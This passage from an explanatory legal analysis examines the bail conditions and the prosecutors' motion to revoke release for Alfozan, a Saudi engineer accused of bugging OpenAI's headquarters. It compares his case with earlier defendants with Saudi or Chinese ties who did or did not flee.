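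Alfozan was to pay $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and his three friends guaranteed the rest. This dealt with the objection to the consulate's letter, because nobody asked the court to rely on Saudi money.

The November bond did less to address Tse's other worry, that Saudi Arabia might repay Alfozan after he fled. He would still lose only money, which a government could replace. His own stake was about half of what he had offered in October. If there were a 60% chance of full repayment, as in the earlier illustration, his expected personal loss would fall from $400,000 to $200,000.

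The friends' guarantee makes up for at least part of that. If they share it equally, each could lose about $167,000. But federal bonds commonly make every surety liable for the full amount, so a single friend with a house and savings could owe $500,000. Most people would find it harder to leave three old friends with that debt than to forfeit a deposit.

How strongly the three friends' potential loss discourages him from leaving depends on who they are. If they have large technology fortunes, they might easily absorb it. He would have a much stronger reason to stay if they had pledged their homes. It would also be easier for someone to quietly repay three people than a larger group.

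Alfozan had no salary and needed to pay for rent, food and perhaps lawyers during the case, which was a practical reason not to take everything he had. But the order may have left him with about $500,000 in savings, which could also pay for an escape. A judge can reduce that risk by requiring a defendant to get permission before moving large sums or sending money abroad. Reports of the November order do not mention such a condition.

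### The travel limit and the ankle monitor

Tse restricted Alfozan to Northern California and ordered him to wear a location-tracking ankle monitor. If the reports are complete, these terms were much less strict than the home confinement his lawyers had offered in October, when they failed to win his release. The defense had also offered to surrender his passport, and Tse very probably required this, since the other travel conditions would make little sense if he could keep it.

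"Northern California" probably means the court's district, which runs along the coast from Monterey County to the Oregon border. The limit keeps Alfozan far from Mexico, which is roughly 500 miles south of San Francisco. He also cannot go without permission to the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles, where he might ask for a new passport, although a consular officer could travel to him or send papers by courier.

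But the district also contains the international airports at San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Alfozan could reach any of them without leaving the district, so the travel limit alone would not trigger an alarm on his way to a flight. Supervising officers can program many monitors to send an alert when the wearer enters a particular place. Alerts for the airports would guard against the danger Tse described in October better than a boundary at Monterey would.

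The monitor determines its position from satellite signals and reports it over a mobile phone network. It can alert officers when the wearer crosses a set boundary, damages the strap or lets the battery run down, but it cannot physically stop him from leaving. Someone must notice the alert, decide it is not a fault, try to reach him, and then get officers to wherever he has gone. Noonan had this delay in mind when he doubted that a monitor would stop Mohan.

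The delay is probably short enough for officers to stop him from leaving on an ordinary commercial flight. If Alfozan cut the strap at home and drove to San Francisco's airport for a flight to Istanbul, he would have to check in, pass through security and wait at the gate, which normally takes well over an hour. He would also need a replacement passport, and the airline would have to send his name to border officials before takeoff. Officers who acted promptly on the alarm would have a good chance of catching him.

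A drive to the Mexican border would give them even more time, perhaps eight hours, though they would no longer know which car he was in.

A private plane would be harder to stop. Passengers can board at a small airfield within minutes of arriving. Pilots of private aircraft leaving the country must send border officials a passenger list at least an hour before departure, but people already helping a fugitive might leave his name off it. If the plane was waiting when Alfozan cut the monitor's strap, he might be gone before anyone could respond to the alarm. Such an escape would take organized help, and probably a foreign government's cooperation where he landed. The monitor therefore protects quite well against Alfozan fleeing alone, but much less well against an escape with the kind of Saudi help that prosecutors fear.

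The monitor also doesn't prevent planning, since Alfozan can talk to relatives and recruiters abroad from home. A judge could forbid him to contact the member of the royal family who had tried to recruit him, or any Saudi official, except through his lawyer. He could easily break that condition in secret, but a proven breach would give prosecutors a strong reason to ask for his return to jail. None of the conditions described in news reports limits such contact.

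### The motion to revoke his release

On November 25, the day Alfozan was due to leave jail, prosecutors filed their motion to revoke his release. Prosecutors can ask a court to keep a defendant in jail until a district judge rules on such a motion. KQED reported on December 3 that Alfozan was out on bond, so Missakian's office either did not ask for this or did not succeed.

Prosecutors argued that Alfozan's Saudi connections gave him an incentive to leave and that he had no incentive to see the case through. They wrote that this was as true in November as it had been in October, when "the magistrate court initially ordered him detained."

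This is a sensible argument against Tse's ruling, because someone who isn't a spy may still flee a wiretapping charge. Alfozan's wife and son had left, he had lost his job, and he could live freely in Riyadh, whether or not any Saudi official knew about the recorder. Tse applied a different test from the one in the Bail Reform Act if he released Alfozan only because prosecutors could not prove espionage.

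Alfozan's incentive to stay had weakened in one respect. His citizenship interview was due in November, and he spent most of that month in jail, so he had almost certainly missed it unless it was scheduled for the last few days.

The word "equally" is still too strong. In October, Alfozan had been warned in a filing that more serious charges might follow. By late November he faced a one-count indictment and, according to his lawyer, there had been an admission that investigators had found nothing new, so he had less reason to expect a long sentence. Three friends would also now lose money if he fled, which gave him a personal reason to come to court that the consulate had not.

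Alfozan's incentive to leave is only part of the legal test. The court must also ask whether release conditions would reasonably assure that he appears, and those conditions had changed since October. A district judge could accept everything prosecutors said about his reasons for leaving and still find the bond and monitor sufficient, so to win, prosecutors needed to explain how he would get past them. Their best argument was probably that he would have outside help, since neither his friends' guarantee nor the monitor would do much to stop a government willing to fly him out.

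The evidence of Saudi government help is weaker than the October headlines suggested. In 凤凰网's November account, prosecutors alleged that the government paid for a flight that was canceled, and that the military official then booked seats to Qatar for Alfozan's wife and son. This supports the earlier explanation that a relative paid for the flight she took, after the government had paid for one she didn't take. The government's other contribution was the consulate's offer of bond money, which Tse's order left out.

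In reply to the motion, Rizk said Alfozan was complying fully with his release conditions and was not going to flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Alfozan had been out for only about eight days when that story appeared, a short time to show that he could be trusted on bond. But he could have learned almost immediately that prosecutors wanted him back in jail and that a judge might send him there on December 3. Anyone who meant to flee had a strong reason to do it before that hearing.

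Alfozan's eight days of compliance should reassure a judge less if fleeing would have taken longer to arrange. A judge who thought on November 25 that there was a 20% chance he intended to flee should lower that estimate to about 11% if half the people with that intention would have gone within eight days. If arranging a passport and transport takes so long that only one in ten would have gone, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. The second figure seems closer to the truth for someone with an ankle monitor and no passport, so the eight days help him only a little. Motamedi, who had been free for about six weeks, had a better record.

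The dispute over whether Rizk's information was new probably matters less now than it did in front of Tse. In a fresh review, a district judge can consider what has happened since the first hearing, including the friends' guarantee and Alfozan's conduct on release. The judge can also change the conditions without choosing between Tse's two rulings. Home confinement, an alarm at the airports and a ban on contact with Saudi officials would each address a weakness in the reported November terms. The defense had already offered home confinement in October.

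The hearing was set for 1 p.m. on Thursday, December 3. Its result was not available as of December 5.

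## Earlier defendants who could have fled abroad, and what they did

Prosecutors expect Alfozan to leave for Saudi Arabia if he stays free, but Rizk expects him to come to court. Earlier defendants have faced a similar choice, several of them in the same federal district.

News coverage of the bail dispute does not mention either side citing these earlier cases. Al-Monitor, for instance, names no previous defendant in its account of the October ruling. Missakian's office prosecuted most of these cases, so it must know them well.

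### Leaving before an arrest

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship and joined Twitter in San Francisco in 2013. The FBI accuses him of looking up the private data of more than 6,000 Twitter users in 2015 on behalf of Saudi officials. On December 2, 2015, Twitter confronted him, put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out. He was on a plane with his wife and daughter by about seven the next morning.

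In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Letitia Wu reconstructed that night from phone records and agents' surveillance of Alzabarah. He left Twitter at 4:29 p.m. At 7:18 an associate picked him up outside his home and drove him around the area while calling a Saudi official's phone. Shortly after eight, that official spoke for nearly four minutes with the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. The consul general called Alzabarah at 12:21 a.m., and the two were in touch again during Alzabarah's layover in Los Angeles. Alzabarah resigned by email while in flight.

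The records show who called whom and for how long, but not what anyone said. Still, so many calls in one evening, followed by a flight at dawn, make it very likely that the consul general knew Alzabarah was leaving. Within a month, according to Wu, Alzabarah was using an email address at a charitable foundation that the official ran.

Alzabarah broke no promise to a court by leaving, because prosecutors did not charge him until November 2019, almost four years later. The agents watching him in 2015 presumably had no warrant to stop him. In Alfozan's case, the FBI got a sealed warrant and arrested him three days before his flight. Alzabarah's departure therefore reveals little about whether a bond and an ankle monitor would keep a defendant from fleeing. It better shows how fast a frightened employee can leave with a government's help. Alfozan, by comparison, was still in San Francisco four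 days after he allegedly found the recorder gone.

Alzabarah had another reason to hurry because Twitter sponsored his work visa, and he told an assistant manager at his apartment complex that he might face deportation. Alfozan's permanent residence did not depend on OpenAI. The FBI also alleges that Alzabarah had spent months working for the people who helped him, while prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with working for anyone.

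An earlier trip by Alzabarah is more useful to the defense. He spent about a month in Saudi Arabia in the summer of 2015, on leave that Twitter had approved. While there, he wrote himself a note saying he wanted "a permanent position" that would secure his family's future. He then flew back to San Francisco and stayed until Twitter confronted him. A Saudi engineer can evidently visit home and think about a career there without meaning to disappear, even if the FBI is right about what else Alzabarah was doing. The comparison helps Alfozan less now, because being caught seems to have changed Alzabarah's mind, and Alfozan has been caught too.

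The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, involved a one-way ticket. The US Department of Justice alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023, raising money for one of them, and returned in late 2023 to present his own start-up to investors in Beijing. That December, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

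He came back from both trips. According to the indictment, he then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, two days after his last day at Google. FBI agents searched his home on January 6. He was still in Newark, California, when agents arrested him there two months later. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors tied him to Chinese companies but did not allege, when they announced the charges, that China's government had helped him travel.

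The search may have changed Ding's plans, so his staying does not prove that he had an innocent reason for buying the ticket. Still, his one-way booking was a poor predictor of where he would be two months later, even though a jury later convicted him.

Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, took paternity leave in April 2018 and spent part of it in China. When he returned, he told Apple he was resigning to work for a Chinese electric-car company. FBI agents searched his home in June and arrested him on July 7 at San Jose's airport as he was about to fly to China. According to the FBI's complaint, he had bought a round-trip ticket at the last minute. A return leg is cheap enough that someone who never means to use it can buy one anyway, which is another reason not to read too much into Alfozan's one-way ticket. The date of purchase is more informative, because Zhang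 bought his ticket after the FBI had questioned him, while Alfozan's lawyers say he bought his before anyone had found a recorder.

Another Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, flew to Guangzhou the night agents searched his home in June 2018. Like Alzabarah, he left while still legally free to go. Prosecutors did not announce charges against him until 2023, when he was in China.

### Staying to face the charge

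Zhang did not get away, and his conduct afterward is more relevant to Alfozan's case. A judge released him with a location monitor. Prosecutors still called him a flight risk in late 2019, but he kept coming to court. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets, which carried up to ten years, and received a 120-day sentence in 2024.

Ahmad Abouammo's case, unlike Zhang's, involved Saudi Arabia. Abouammo, a US and Lebanese citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors charged him in the same complaint as Alzabarah. They said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in exchange for a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He faced up to ten years in prison for acting as a Saudi agent and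 up to another 20 for giving the FBI a fake invoice.

Agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018 and arrested him 13 months later. In between, he traveled to Lebanon and came back. A magistrate judge in Seattle ordered his release on November 8, 2019, and prosecutors appealed the same afternoon. They argued that Alzabarah had fled within hours of being confronted, that Saudi Arabia had helped others escape and that it might pay Abouammo to flee too, Courthouse News reported. They said he would be easier to tempt because he had filed for bankruptcy. They also said the court could not tell what he would do after being charged from the fact that he had stayed before.

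That last point is partly convincing, because a formal charge makes prison much more likely. But if judges accepted it, a defendant would have almost no way to earn their trust. Judge William Alsup was not persuaded and ordered Abouammo's release on November 19, though he delayed the order so that prosecutors could appeal again. The next day, a magistrate judge in San Francisco refused to overrule him, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors then appealed to Judge Edward Chen, who had taken over the case that week. On November 21, Chen became the fourth judge to order Abouammo's release.

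Chen required a $50,000 bond, with Abouammo's wife, sister and uncle as sureties. Abouammo, his wife and their three children had to surrender their passports, and he had to accept GPS monitoring and travel limits. According to Courthouse News, Chen relied on the family's roots in Washington State and on the fact that Abouammo had passed up chances to flee.

Abouammo left jail that day and stayed for his trial. On August 9, 2022, a jury convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on five, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Chen sentenced him in December to 42 months in prison. He gave Abouammo until March 31, 2023, to surrender, according to the US Department of Justice. Abouammo knew the length of his sentence during those three and a half months, and he served it rather than flee.

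The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing because the trial court had used an outdated measure of loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). He left prison in June 2025. On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction over the invoice because he had created it in Seattle and should not have been tried on that count in San Francisco. The ruling, *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026), did not affect his other convictions and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

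Prosecutors made many of the same arguments about Abouammo that they now make about Alfozan. Abouammo faced six times Alfozan's maximum sentence, on a bond one-twentieth the size, and did not flee. His case counts against the idea that a Saudi connection and a serious charge are enough to predict flight. It doesn't prove that prosecutors misjudged the risk, since even a defendant with a 30% chance of fleeing will probably appear in court.

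Abouammo's family is the main reason to be careful about comparing him with Alfozan. Abouammo's wife and children came to his hearings in San Francisco that week, and none of them could easily leave the country without a passport. To flee, he would have had to abandon them or get five people out of the country. Alfozan's wife and son are already in Saudi Arabia. Chen also contrasted Abouammo with Alzabarah, who he said faced more severe allegations and was "a Saudi citizen". Alfozan is also a Saudi citizen, but he hasn't been charged with anything as serious as what Alzabarah allegedly did.

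### Fleeing on bail with Saudi money

Abdulrahman Noorah fled the country, as prosecutors fear Alfozan will. He was a Saudi college student in Portland, Oregon, whose speeding car struck and killed 15-year-old Fallon Smart in 2016. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, hit-and-run and reckless driving. The court first set bail at around $250,000, and a judge later raised it to about $1 million, according to The Spokesman-Review. Oregon's rules required him to deposit only 10%, and his lawyers soon brought a $100,000 check from the Saudi government.

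Noorah gave up his passport and wore an ankle monitor. On a Saturday afternoon in June 2017, a large black SUV collected him from the house where he was staying. ProPublica's *Saudi Fugitives Accused of Serious Crimes Get Help to Flee* reported that someone later found the monitor by a roadside and that he was in Saudi Arabia within about a week. Oregon authorities did not learn where he was for more than a year. Investigators suspect that Saudi operatives gave him a new passport and perhaps provided a private jet, but the State Department told a senator that officials had "no concrete, credible evidence" of how he escaped.

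Tse set nearly the same conditions for Alfozan in November, except for the source of the money. Noorah's deposit came from the Saudi government, so he lost none of his own savings when he fled, whereas Alfozan and his three friends would lose their own money if Alfozan fled. This difference suggests that Tse was right in October to worry about the consulate's offer to pay. It gives less reassurance about the monitor, which failed in Portland just as Noonan had predicted in *Townsend*.

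Noorah disappeared two weeks before his trial according to ProPublica, or nine days before it according to *Declassified FBI bulletin says Saudi officials help their citizens flee*, a CNN report published by KVIA. On either account, he waited until the trial was close. Alfozan's good conduct in his first eight days of release is therefore weak evidence of how he would behave in the week before a trial, and a judge who leaves him free might reasonably tighten the conditions as that date approaches.

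Two other Saudi students in Oregon fled after their government paid for their release. It paid $65,000 to get Ali Alhamoud, an 18-year-old facing a rape charge, out of jail, and he boarded a plane within hours. In 2015 the Saudi consulate put up $500,000 for Waleed Ali Alharthi, whom prosecutors had charged over child sexual abuse material. The court took Alharthi's passport, but he somehow got a new one on his way to Mexico City. Investigators believe he then flew to Paris.

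Alharthi's route shows a gap in the usual precautions. Homeland Security and military officials told ProPublica that an arrest or pending charge would not necessarily alert airlines or border officers when a foreigner left the country. If that is still true, taking Alfozan's passport helps only as long as nobody issues him another. After that, the court would have to rely on his monitor's alarm.

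### What U.S. officials concluded about Saudi help

Current and former American officials told ProPublica that Saudi diplomats, intelligence officers and others had repeatedly helped fellow citizens escape criminal charges by paying bail, hiring lawyers, arranging travel and covering the bonds that fugitives forfeited. Tse asked in October whether Saudi Arabia would reimburse Alfozan, and by these officials' account it has covered such losses before.

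The FBI reached a similar view in an intelligence bulletin dated August 29, 2019. It assessed with high confidence that Saudi officials "almost certainly" help their citizens flee the United States to avoid legal trouble, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Wyden and Merkley Denounce Saudi Meddling*. The government released the bulletin, heavily redacted, in January 2020 under a law written by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon.

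The FBI also wrote in the bulletin that Saudi officials secretly removed citizens because seeing them go through American courts was more embarrassing than having Washington find out, HuffPost reported. Some of the people the officials helped faced nothing more serious than traffic charges. If the FBI is right, Saudi officials could want Alfozan home even if he were neither a spy nor a valuable engineer.

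This is much better evidence than the plane tickets for Alfozan's family that Saudi officials might help organize an escape. The Saudi embassy rejects the whole account. Its spokesman told ProPublica that the government does not help people evade justice or issue travel documents to citizens involved in legal proceedings. He did not explain how several students had got home while facing charges, which makes the denial fairly weak.

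The bulletin is of seriously limited use to a bail judge, though, because it describes a government's general practice and so applies equally to every Saudi defendant. A court that treated it as enough would in effect be jailing people for their nationality, which *Motamedi* does not allow. Prosecutors would need to connect the practice to Alfozan, and the consulate's letter is their best link. The same Los Angeles consulate appears in the accounts of Alzabarah's flight and Noorah's bail, but that could simply be because a consulate there would normally handle Saudi citizens' problems on the West Coast.

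The rate of flight also can't be calculated from these cases. The Oregonian newspaper identified more than 20 Saudis who had fled legal trouble in the United States and Canada since 1988, some before they were charged. Nobody has published how many Saudis were released on similar charges and came back to court. If 20 people fled, the rate would be 50% out of 40 releases but only 2% out of 1,000. The known cases are skewed heavily toward escapes, because a student who posts bail with the consulate's money and then pleads guilty doesn't make the news.

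Helping a fugitive may also have become riskier for Saudi officials since Noorah disappeared. In 2023 the State Department agreed to revoke the visas of foreign officials who help suspects flee, including by removing ankle monitors or arranging aircraft. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced the pledge when he stopped blocking the nominee for ambassador to Riyadh. Two years later Wyden (2025) was still asking the department how it had carried out the policy. Losing a visa is a modest penalty for an official whose government can post him elsewhere.
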